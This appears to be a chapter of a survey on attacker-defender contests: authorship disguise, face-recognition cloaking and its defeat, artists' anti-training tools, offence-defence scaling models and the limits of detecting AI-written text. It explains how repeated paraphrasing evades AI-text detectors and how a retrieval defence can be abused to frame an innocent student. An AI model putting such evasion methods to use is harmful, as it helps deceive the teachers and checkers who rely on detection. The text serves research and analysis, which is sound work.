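Disguising a text can itself leave traces. The *Federalist Papers* are 85 essays published anonymously in the late eighteenth century to persuade New York to ratify the American constitution, and most studies attribute the disputed ones to James Madison. In 2006 Gary Kacmarcik and Michael Gamon calculated that about 14 changes per 1,000 words would make a recogniser attribute the disputed essays to Alexander Hamilton instead. They changed only the measurements taken from the essays, so the study produced no rewritten text for anyone to read.

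*A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes unmasking, a technique that caught this disguise. The analyst trains a classifier to tell two texts apart, deletes the features it relied on most, retrains it and repeats the process. If two different people wrote the texts, accuracy falls slowly, because they differ in many habits. If one person wrote both and altered their style in one, accuracy drops steeply, presumably because the alteration changed only a few features, and deleting them leaves little to distinguish the texts.

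Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, tried a more direct remedy for the recogniser by training it on disguised writing. They took 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers and disguised them with two programs. DS-PAN simplifies sentences by fixed rules. Mutant-X repeatedly swaps words, keeping the changes that make a recogniser less sure of the author. Both programs were public, so an attacker could run them on the bloggers' known posts to produce the training data. This is adversarial training, the method that had held up best for images, except that here the attacker uses it. With 15 bloggers, random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

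| Recogniser trained on | Undisguised posts | Posts disguised by DS-PAN | Posts disguised by Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| DS-PAN output | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X output | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Output of both programs | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Originals and output of both | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

An attacker who knew that the author had used Mutant-X recovered almost all the lost accuracy, going from 44.3% to 75.7%. Against DS-PAN, such an attacker recovered about two thirds of the loss. DS-PAN makes more and larger changes to the text and does more harm to its meaning.

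Knowing which program had disguised the posts mattered a great deal. Training on Mutant-X's output did not help against DS-PAN, and accuracy fell slightly, from 50.7% to 48.5%. An attacker who trains on everything avoids this problem but recognises undisguised posts less well (66.3% against 76.7%), perhaps partly because fewer of the training posts were originals. When some people use a disguising program, it can therefore give a little protection to people who don't.

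The experiment favours the attacker, who has only 15 suspects and knows that the author is one of them. The disguises were also poor by later standards. Mutant-X turned "I'm not an expert" into "I am non an expert", and a careful reader would notice that the text had been altered. Rewriting by large language models, which came soon afterwards, reads far better.

Zhai and colleagues point out that a new disguising program, whose output the attacker can't obtain, would weaken this kind of training. But if the program later becomes public, the attacker can train on its output and re-examine the old post. Some newer ideas would be even easier to undo. Dilworth (2025), in *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution*, proposes inserting invisible characters into a text to confuse the measurements, but has not tested the effect and concedes that a recogniser could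 remove them.

### Altered photographs

Half a million people downloaded software that offered a similar defence against face recognition. A typical recognition system uses a *feature extractor*, a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a long list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give nearby lists. The operator collects named photographs from the web and stores their lists. To identify a stranger, the system computes the list for the new photograph and returns the name attached to the nearest stored list.

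Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, proposed spoiling the stored lists. Before posting a photograph *x*, the user's computer picks a picture *x*<sub>T</sub> of somebody who looks very different, and searches for a small change δ, which Shan and colleagues call a cloak. The search minimises

distance( Φ(*x*<sub>T</sub>), Φ(*x* + δ) ), subject to |δ| < ρ

where Φ is the feature extractor and ρ limits how visible the change may be. In their illustration, the software alters photographs of the actress Gwyneth Paltrow so that their lists lie close to those of the actor Patrick Dempsey, though people looking at the pictures see no difference. A recogniser that collects the altered pictures stores the wrong lists under Paltrow's name. When a street camera later films her, the nearest list belongs to someone else.

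The altered photograph is an adversarial example that the user plants in the recogniser's training data, a technique called *data poisoning*. Shan and colleagues reported that it protected users from recognition more than 95% of the time however the operator trained the recogniser, and every time against the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They acknowledged that the protection depends on users altering most of the pictures of themselves that reach the web, including those that friends and employers post.

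Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, accepted that the cloaks fooled many existing recognisers and argued that this did not matter. The user has to alter a picture before posting it, and the operator chooses how to train afterwards. The alteration must therefore defeat every recogniser that anyone builds from then on. (Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the user the attacker, as is usual in work on data poisoning, but the user is the one with something to protect.)

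They tested this on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, using Fawkes and a similar program called LowKey. In each run they altered all of one celebrity's posted pictures, and they averaged the results over 20 celebrities. An ordinary recogniser failed on 55% to 77% of new photographs of the protected people, compared with 8% for everyone else.

The researchers then let the operator adapt. Because the protection programs were public, the operator could run them on other people's photographs and train the feature extractor to give an altered picture the same list of numbers as its original. After this training, the recogniser made no more mistakes on protected users than on anybody else. A separate classifier could also tell altered pictures from clean ones with 99.8% precision and recall, so a government could use it to identify people trying to hide.

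An operator could overcome Fawkes without trying to counter it, by waiting for newer recognisers. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the errors of only the recogniser it was designed against. An updated version in April 2021 made a newer recogniser fail every time and worked on several older ones, but not on MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey defeated MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from images and captions. Nobody was known to be using CLIP for face recognition at the time, so this result shows what an operator could have done but is weaker evidence about the systems then in use.

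The same decay appears outside face recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered ordinary photographs to fool four image classifiers available in 2015. A model from December 2015 labelled 8% of the altered photographs correctly, and a model from October 2020 labelled 57% correctly. Accuracy on unaltered photographs rose much less, from 76% to 83%. The later models were not built to resist this attack, but improvements made for other reasons also made the old alterations less effective.

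### Why a better disguise comes too late

Releasing stronger versions, as spammers and filter operators had done for years, worked less well for the protection programs because users' older pictures remained exposed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with Fawkes, whose improved cloak had always defeated a particular recogniser. When half of a person's pictures carried the first cloak and half the improved one, that recogniser failed on only 6% of new photographs, because it could learn the face from the older pictures.

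The operator can also train only on older pictures. If in 2022 he finds a training method that defeats every cloak in use up to 2020, he can use pictures from 2020 and before, and no later cloak will affect his system. This works because faces change slowly, and a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise that person at 30. Many people had unaltered pictures online before the first of these programs existed, so cloaking their later pictures does not protect them from an operator who trains on the earlier ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also found that a single unaltered picture among the altered ones could greatly weaken the protection.

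I would separate writing from photographs at this point, though the two are often discussed together.

A face-recognition operator uses the altered photographs as reference images and can leave out the newest ones. Someone trying to identify the author of a disguised text uses the author's ordinary named work for reference, and the disguised text is what he needs to identify. He can't leave it out, so an author who uses the best program available today gains something, at least until a recogniser catches up with that program.

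To be worth posting, an altered photograph also has to look like the person in it, so it still contains the information that a better recogniser needs. An anonymous text has to keep only its meaning. If a rewrite removes the author's habits completely, no later recogniser can recover them. The accuracy that Zhai and colleagues recovered suggests that the programs of 2022 had mostly covered up these habits rather than removed them. Whether language models can remove them is a question for the years after 2022.

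### Artists' images

Artists have tried the same kind of defence against image generators, which can learn to copy a painter's style from a handful of works. The Fawkes group at the University of Chicago made Glaze, which alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns a different style, and Nightshade, which alters pictures so that they damage models trained on them.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues bypassed Glaze and two similar tools with simple methods, such as running the pictures through ordinary upscaling software. People who compared the resulting imitations found that most of the protection was gone. In 2025, Foerster and colleagues presented *LightShed*, a program that detects Nightshade's alterations almost perfectly and then removes them.

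The Glaze website warns that its protection may not be permanent, because a future algorithm could overcome it and expose art that people have already posted. Nightshade's makers say it is meant to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until paying artists looks like the better choice. That is a reasonable aim, much like what spam filters achieved. But it depends on removing the alterations staying expensive, and a program such as LightShed needs training only once before anyone can run it on millions of pictures. If protection fails after some years, an artist whose work has already earned most of its money loses less than a dissident does.

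### What would reverse the order of moves

Hiding from a recogniser can be modelled as a leader-follower game. The person hiding moves first, and the recogniser's operator can respond with methods that did not exist when the disguise was chosen. A test on the day of publication measures only the risk from current recognisers, but the person needs to know the highest risk they will face for as long as being identified could harm them. Suppose publishing is worth 10 to a writer and being identified would mean a loss of 30. At a 20% chance of identification, the average loss is 6, so publishing is worthwhile. If a recogniser trained on the disguise later raises the chance to 50%, the average loss is 15, and the writer would have done better not to publish. A source who needs cover only until a trial ends can therefore rely on today's figure far more safely than a dissident who needs it for life.

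The order of moves reverses when the person hides at the moment of recognition. Someone who walks past a camera in specially printed glasses, or with a patterned sticker on a hat, is responding to a recogniser that its operator has already installed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this favours the person hiding, for the same reason that adversarial examples favour whoever makes them. Shan and colleagues had rejected the approach because the accessories are conspicuous and the wearer needs full access to the recogniser, which the operator can replace. Moving second therefore helps only a person who can find out which recogniser is in use, and few people can test their glasses against a police system.

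Secrecy could also help the person who moves first. The adaptive operator succeeded because he could run the public program himself. If each user's program altered photographs using secret randomness, training on one person's pictures might not help an operator recognise another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call designing such a program an open problem. Even if one existed, it would not protect users from an operator who waits for better recognisers.

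They conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition more than they need better cloaks. A law could also change the order of moves. The wearer of the glasses keeps the advantage only if the operator does not save the film, because a later recogniser can examine saved film just as it can examine a published picture. If operators had to delete footage within days, they would have to identify people with the recogniser they have at the time.

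## A model of what happens as both sides invest more, 2019 to 2021

In the contests over spam, images and faces, the advantage usually went to whoever moved last or needed fewer resources. AI can also make both sides better at the same task at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that such equal gains often don't cancel out. In their models, equal growth in investment helps the attacker while both sides are weak and the defender once both are strong.

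### The balance as a function of investment

Scholars of war call the relative ease of attack and defence the *offence-defence balance*, and they often state it as a ratio of costs. If a state must spend $3 million on its army to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this definition assumes the same ratio at every scale, so $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million.

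They start instead from a *contest success function*:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the success the attacker can expect on average. Success might mean territory captured, secrets stolen or the chance of winning. Investment can mean money or capability, such as how many soldiers an army has or how many software flaws a team can find. If it means capability, a better AI model raises investment even when nobody spends more.

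The function gives two measures of the balance. *Success-from-a-ratio* is the attacker's success at a fixed ratio of the two investments, such as one to one. *Ratio-for-success* is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves a given level of success. Higher values favour the attacker on both measures, and both can change as the two sides invest more, even if neither gets a new weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it *offensive-then-defensive scaling* when the attacker's prospects first rise with investment and then fall.

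### Armies on a border

The simplest example is an invasion. The defender doesn't know which points along a border the attacker will strike, so he spreads his troops evenly among them. The attacker masses troops at a few points, up to a limit beyond which they get in each other's way. Defending is easier than attacking, so the attacker loses two troops for every defender lost and needs more than twice as many troops at a point to break through.

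Suppose the border has ten points and no more than one unit of troops fits at each. With equal armies, the formula gives these results:

| Size of each army | Points attacked | Attackers at each | Defenders at each | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A larger army lets the attacker strike at more points but not put more troops at any one of them, while the defender's line gets thicker everywhere. Growth on both sides favours the attacker at first, because of the extra points, and the defender later, because of the thicker line. When each side has five units, the defender stops the attack everywhere, although half of his border points face no attack.

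Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Cost was apparently a significant reason France had not extended them along the Belgian border, so France might have done better if both sides had had twice the money. Nobody can test this claim, but it makes sense because a wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it.

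### A program with 20 flaws

The second model concerns *zero days*, software flaws that the developers don't know about. Both sides search the same program. The defender repairs what he finds, and the attacker can use anything the defender has missed. If the program has N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker's expected number of zero days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

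The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed.

If a program has 20 flaws and each side finds each flaw independently with probability *p*, the attacker holds an average of 20*p*(1 − *p*) zero days. The chance that the attacker holds at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))²⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Zero days the attacker holds, on average | Chance that he holds at least one |
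|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

When both sides search badly, they rarely find the same flaw, so almost every flaw the attacker finds is a zero day. At that stage, better tools mostly give the attacker more zero days. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, further improvement on both sides removes zero days faster than it adds them.

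The average number of zero days and the chance of at least one both peak when each side finds 50% of the flaws. Between 50% and 90%, the average falls by almost two thirds, but the chance of at least one falls only from 99.7% to 85%. An intruder who needs only one way in cares about that chance. It drops below one half only when both sides find about 96.5% of the flaws, or about 99.7% in a program with 200 flaws. The defensive phase may therefore begin long before anyone is safe, and it lasts longest in large programs.

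### Where the pattern fails

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce the pattern. A fully guarded point must be safe, enough investment must guard every point, smaller investments must leave gaps, and an attack must fail overall if it fails at every point. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors would hit one another long before they formed a wall around a ship. Growth on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker. If 10 missiles face 10 interceptors that each stop their target 80% of the time, two get through on average, and if 100 face 100, 20 get through. Spam is similar, since a filter that lets through a fixed share of messages lets through ten times as many when spammers send ten times as many.

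The software model also depends on assumptions that may not hold with AI, including equal access to the tools. If the attacker's chance of finding each flaw rises to 50% while the defender's stays at 10%, the attacker holds 9 zero days on average instead of 1.8. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's approach to organisations that face this kind of gap because they are slow to adopt AI. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses a different model and finds a similar result. When the appearance of flaws, attacks and defence all sped up fourfold, the expected number of exposed flaws did not change, but it grew substantially when defence did not speed up. Restricting an AI model to defenders, as Anthropic has tried to do, creates the opposite gap. If the defender's chance of finding each flaw is 50% and the attacker's is 10%,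 the attacker holds 1 zero day on average.

The assumption of instant repair matters even more. The model treats a flaw that both sides find as harmless, but the defender still has to write a repair and get users to install it. Suppose a share *s* of these shared flaws remains unrepaired when the attacker strikes. The share of all flaws he can use is then *p*(1 − *p*) + *sp*². With *p* at 99% and only one shared flaw in ten unrepaired, his chance of having at least one usable flaw is 90%, compared with 18% under instant repair. If half or more remain unrepaired, every equal improvement in both sides' searching helps the attacker. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that the slower of discovery and repair sets the limit on defence. With a fixed budget, the defender does best to balance the two.

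Programmers also keep writing new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that none appeared during the period they modelled, and they expected defence to win in the long run only if flaws were discovered faster than programmers added new ones. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a stock of flaws that new code keeps adding to.

Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws, its programmers add 10 a week, and searching finds 1% of the undiscovered flaws each week, which is also 10. A tool that searches four times as fast finds 40 in the first week. The number of undiscovered flaws then gradually shrinks to 250, and weekly finds return to 10, because in the long run nobody can find flaws faster than programmers make them. If the company can repair only 15 a week, its backlog of known flaws grows for about 45 weeks, peaks at around 400 and takes nearly three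 years to clear. If AI-written code also pushes new flaws above 15 a week, the backlog never clears.

Faster discovery eventually leaves fewer flaws, but it first brings a dangerous period whose length depends on repair capacity. Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, may be in such a period. According to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), the number of security flaws fixed per release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000, with no sign yet that the stock of flaws is running out.

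Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems in which intruders spread from one to the next. According to the abstract, isolating systems from one another can work better than faster repair in networks with a few heavily connected hubs. But in the results for such a network, doubling repair capacity gave a lower risk score (0.66) than weakening the connections by 60% (0.83). The simulation's settings are guesses, so neither number means much for a real company, but repair again did better.

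The last assumption, that the two sides find flaws independently, is probably wrong in a way that helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe cited inconclusive evidence that human researchers seldom find the same flaw, but they suspected that automated tools would overlap more, which would help defenders. Under the Linux kernel's guidance on *security bugs*, people should now treat any flaw they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to report the same one, "often on the same day". *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of those flaws were already under public discussion. The overlap is still far from complete. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on flaws that other AI systems had found, and spreading the search across different models recovered more of them than repeating it with one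 model.

In the 20-flaw program, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sides' finds halves the attacker's zero days. With *p* at 10%, the attacker's chance of holding at least one falls from 85% to 60%. But this benefit also depends on quick repair, because when both sides find a flaw on the same day, the attacker can use it until the repair reaches users. Overlap also slows repair. *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the complaint that maintainers spend their time sorting duplicate reports of the same flaws.

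### Does the balance ever change much?

Some writers doubt that technology shifts the balance between attack and defence much. Their main evidence is a graph of war deaths per head from 1400 to 2013, which varies a lot from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft. They add that computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s and hackers still haven't overrun the internet. One explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold what he takes, and a hacker must protect his own computers, so a technology that favours attack doesn't clearly favour either side.

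O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. On the graph's logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 to 10 deaths per 100,000 people also looks the same as a rise from 10 to 100, which hides much of the variation. O'Keefe still finds the lack of a trend interesting.

In theory, deaths could stay level, or even fall, as attack became easier, so they may be an unreliable measure of the balance between attack and defence. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) presents a model in which a strong advantage for attackers makes war likely but smaller, quicker and less damaging. States do worst when attackers have a middling advantage, because they need large armies to deter one another and the wars that still happen do more damage.

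The link between the offence-defence balance and war is uncertain. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, calls the evidence for it "decidedly mixed". Two facts support the link. Peace among the major powers has coincided with nuclear weapons, which favour the defender, and neighbouring states have fought far more often than distant ones.

Technology has clearly shifted the balance on land at least once, when machine guns and barbed wire made attacks so deadly that the First World War became a war of trenches. Most analysts had not foreseen this. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe concede that forecasts of such shifts often fail, but they think it is easier to forecast growth in the amount of an existing capability, such as finding flaws, than the arrival of a new kind of weapon.

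*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense Defense Balance* compares fears that the balance between attack and defence will be upset with past predictions that dwindling oil would bring civilisation down. The comparison is reasonable, since people who face more attacks usually spend more on defence. But the level of attacks can stay steady while each side's spending changes a lot. In the game between the writer and the checker, a harsher penalty left the share of AI text at 40% and changed only how often the checker had to run the deep check. Similarly, stable losses to hackers would show that defenders have kept up, but not how much they spent to do so.

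### Forty-four effects and no single answer

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University collected nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about what makes cyber conflict distinctive. Lohn considered how AI might change each one at five levels of progress, from the status quo to breaking through what now look like hard limits. He listed 44 effects and concluded that the field is "too multifaceted for a single answer".

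Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model covers a small part of that list. It includes the argument that attackers need only one success, but leaves out the opposing argument that they must get through every layer of defence. It also leaves out defenders' ability to design their own networks, which may prevent an intruder who exploits a flaw in one program from reaching anything valuable.

Lohn's conclusion partly reflects the study's method, which doesn't estimate the size of each effect and so could hardly produce a net result. The study also describes its assessments as preliminary. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, goes further and argues that defence has more to gain from automation because attacks depend on creative deception. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026) expects openings for attackers in the short term and an advantage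 for defenders in the long term, the same order as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. That model doesn't predict how long the short term lasts, and repair speed is the best guide to that.

The Course Correct, a 2026 essay series, rejects the idea of a single balance between attack and defence. In its invented example, a country must spend three times as much as its neighbour to take half the neighbour's territory, but only an equal amount to take all of it, because the defenders can't cover the whole country. The balance therefore depends on the attacker's goal, as it does in the contest over authorship. A recogniser that names one blogger in five is useful to an attacker who wants to expose some of 100,000 anonymous writers, but an attacker who is after one particular writer will probably fail.

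## Detecting AI-written text and the proofs about its limits, 2023 and 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, teachers and editors wanted a program that could tell its writing from a person's. Over the next two years researchers built several kinds of detector, found an easy way to evade most of them, and published two proofs that seemed to contradict each other about whether detection can work. The proofs still apply, but the detection rates are now only of historical interest because the detectors and the models that wrote the test texts are long out of date.

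### How the early detectors worked

One approach was to train a classifier. OpenAI collected pairs of texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by a language model, and trained another language model to tell them apart. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced the classifier on 31 January and listed its weaknesses. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it flagged 26% of the AI texts and 9% of the human ones. In a school with 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, those rates would mean flagging 26 AI essays and 81 human ones, so about three in four flagged students would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

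Most of the weaknesses OpenAI listed for its classifier apply to any trained classifier. It was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, did much worse outside English, and could give a wrong answer with great confidence on text unlike its training data. OpenAI also warned that people could edit AI text to evade it. The company could retrain the classifier on successful attacks, but thought it "unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long-term".

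The other approach needs no training. A language model generates one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and mostly picking likely ones. A text to which the model gives a high probability may therefore have been generated by it. Probability alone is a crude test, because predictable human writing also scores well. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the probability of each text with that of slightly altered copies.

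A second model makes up to 100 copies of the text, replacing about 15% of the words in each. The suspected model then scores the original and all the copies, and the detector computes

*d* = log *p*(original) − average of log *p*(copies)

where *p* is the probability that the suspected model gives to a text. A model has already chosen wording it favours, so altering its text nearly always lowers the probability. Altering a person's text may raise or lower it. Suppose a machine-written paragraph scores −200 and its copies average −215, while a human paragraph scores −260 and its copies average −261. Then *d* is 15 for the first and 1 for the second. The detector divides *d* by the spread of the copies' scores and flags the text if the result passes a threshold.

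DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95 on fake news articles by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier probability test. It also worked about as well in German as in English, whereas OpenAI's older trained classifiers failed completely on German. But someone checking a text has to guess which model wrote it and obtain that model's probabilities, which ChatGPT did not provide. Accuracy dropped when Mitchell and colleagues scored a text with a different model from the one that wrote it.

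Later versions reduced these problems. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids the copies by comparing each token with the alternatives the model might have produced at that point. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the probabilities that companies with closed models do not release.

### Rewriting and the retrieval defence

DetectGPT would have performed worse in a school than its AUROC figures suggested. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human texts. At that threshold, DetectGPT caught 70% of the passages by GPT-2, an old and small model, but only 14% of those by the larger OPT-13B and none by GPT-3.5, which belongs to the family of models behind ChatGPT.

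Krishna and colleagues also built Dipper, the rewording program that did little to hide personal facts in the *GRASP* experiment. They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same foreign novels, so that it learned to put the same content in other words. The user chooses how much of the wording to change and how far to reorder the content. One pass at the strongest setting had these effects on 300-token passages:

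| Detector, at 1% false positives | GPT-2 text | GPT-2 text after rewriting | GPT-3.5 text | GPT-3.5 text after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% | 30.0% | 15.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 13.9% | 1.2% | 7.1% | 1.8% |

By an automatic measure of similarity, 88% to 99% of the rewrites kept the meaning at least as well as a typical human paraphrase. Detection of watermarked text held up best, though it still fell from 100% to 57% on GPT-2. Rewriting GPT-3.5's answers to questions made little difference to OpenAI's classifier, which caught 40.5% of them before and 38.1% after. These detectors already missed most text from newer models before anyone tried to evade them.

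Krishna and colleagues then proposed a defence that compares a text with the model's past outputs instead of analysing its style. The company that runs the model stores everything the model writes. A search program finds the stored output most similar to a submitted text and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. A rewriter changes the words but has to keep the meaning, so the new text still resembles the stored one. An ordinary search method based on shared words found between 96% and 98% of the most heavily rewritten answers.

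That test used a store of 3,000 outputs. In a larger store, more human texts resemble some output by chance, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1%. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, detection of rewritten text fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages in the style of old books, and from 90% to 80.4% for passages in the style of Wikipedia. Krishna and colleagues note that a popular service may answer millions of requests a day, so 15 million outputs may be only a few days' use. The method also needs about 50 tokens, and with 20 it detected fewer than a quarter of the rewrites.

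Storing the output is cheap, at an estimated 5 terabytes a month for ChatGPT in 2023. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the company has to keep what the model wrote for every user, and even a service that answers only yes or no reveals some information about those conversations to outsiders. The defence also doesn't work for models that people run on their own computers, because nobody stores the output.

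Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, attacked the defence by running Dipper repeatedly on its own output. The search still found almost every text after one pass, but fewer than 60% after five. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, discusses whether the rewritten texts still mean the same thing as the originals or the search misses the resemblance. The evidence is mixed. A question-answering model did almost as well on passages Dipper had rewritten five times (95.5%) as on the originals (97%), but human raters judged that only 61% of fifth-round rewrites had kept the content well. By the third round, another rewriting model had changed an Irish women's football team to Northern Ireland's and its wins over Bulgaria and Greece to wins over Spain and Scotland, errors that matter more to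 a student than to a spammer.

Searching a chatbot's stored outputs can also incriminate an innocent writer. A malicious teacher could paste a student's essay into the chatbot and ask for a paraphrase. The company would store the paraphrase, and the search would then match the student's original essay to it. This worked every time Sadasivan and colleagues tried it.

### A limit on every detector that reads only the text

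Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that does not depend on how anyone builds the detector. At a given threshold, a detector flags some set of texts, and its true-positive and false-positive rates are the shares of machine text and human text in that set. The *total variation distance*, or TV, is the largest difference between those two shares that any set of texts can give. It is 0 if people and the machine produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. Therefore

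true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, inside a square with sides of length 1. The best curve that the inequality allows starts at a height of TV, rises in step with the false-positive rate, and reaches the top of the square when the false-positive rate is 1 − TV. The only part of the square above the curve is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area gives the bound:

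AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

In the game between the writer and the checker, if the fine for being caught equals the profit from going undetected, the checker must catch at least half of AI text to deter anybody. With a 1% false positive rate, that is possible only if the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text is at least 0.49.

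Suppose machine and human sentences differ only in how often they contain a comma, with commas in 55% of machine sentences and 45% of human ones. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, and no detector that sees one sentence can have an AUROC above 0.595. A detector that looks for the comma has an AUROC of only 0.55, because it ranks the machine sentence higher in 30.25% of machine-human pairs and ties in 49.5%, and ties count half.

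Krishna and colleagues argue that their retrieval defence contradicts the bound, because its accuracy does not depend on how human the text sounds. They are right that the bound does not cover their defence, since the proof concerns detectors that use only the text, and retrieval also uses the company's store of past outputs.

### What longer texts change

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a checker usually has more than one sentence to examine. Someone who suspects that a program runs a social media account can collect hundreds of the account's posts, count how many sentences have the trait, and flag the account if the count is high.

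In 100 independent sentences, the machine uses a comma in 55 on average and a person in 45, with a typical variation of 5 either way. In 400 sentences, the averages are 220 and 180, and the typical variation is 10. The difference between the averages grows in proportion to the number of sentences, but the random variation grows with the square root of that number.

| Independent sentences | TV between whole texts | AUROC from counting the trait | Machine texts caught at 1% false positives |
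|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.96 | above 0.99 | 95% |

The two proofs agree because the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues applies to the whole text that the checker has, and a small TV between single sentences becomes a large TV between long texts. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the amount of text needed is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the TV for one sentence, so halving δ quadruples the text needed. If the trait appeared in 50.5% of machine sentences and 49.5% of human ones, reaching an AUROC of 0.99 would take about 27,000 sentences, or roughly 540,000 words.

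Even with the wider gap, the detector needs a lot of text. At 20 words a sentence, 400 sentences is 8,000 words, much longer than most school essays, and with 100 sentences the detector misses most machine texts. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that a teacher can't ask a student for several more essays to settle the matter, and that a person may write some of the posts on an automated account. If a person writes half of them, the gap halves and the detector again needs four times as much text.

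They also object that sentences in a document are not independent. If the ten sentences of each paragraph all have the trait or all lack it, 100 sentences carry only as much evidence as ten independent ones, and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.67. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to dependent sentences, but the formula gives a finite answer only when the dependence is weak. With a gap of 0.1 and ten-sentence paragraphs, their measure of dependence, which runs from 0 to 1, must be below about 0.06.

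In their experiments, several existing detectors did better on longer texts, with AUROC rising from around 0.5 to around 0.9 on news and Wikipedia passages. A small rewriting program cut performance by about 15%, but detection still improved with length. They also estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. The 0.97 is probably too optimistic, because six-word sequences seldom repeat and the estimate used only 500 human and 500 AI-written passages. Two collections of purely human text that size would also have looked very different.

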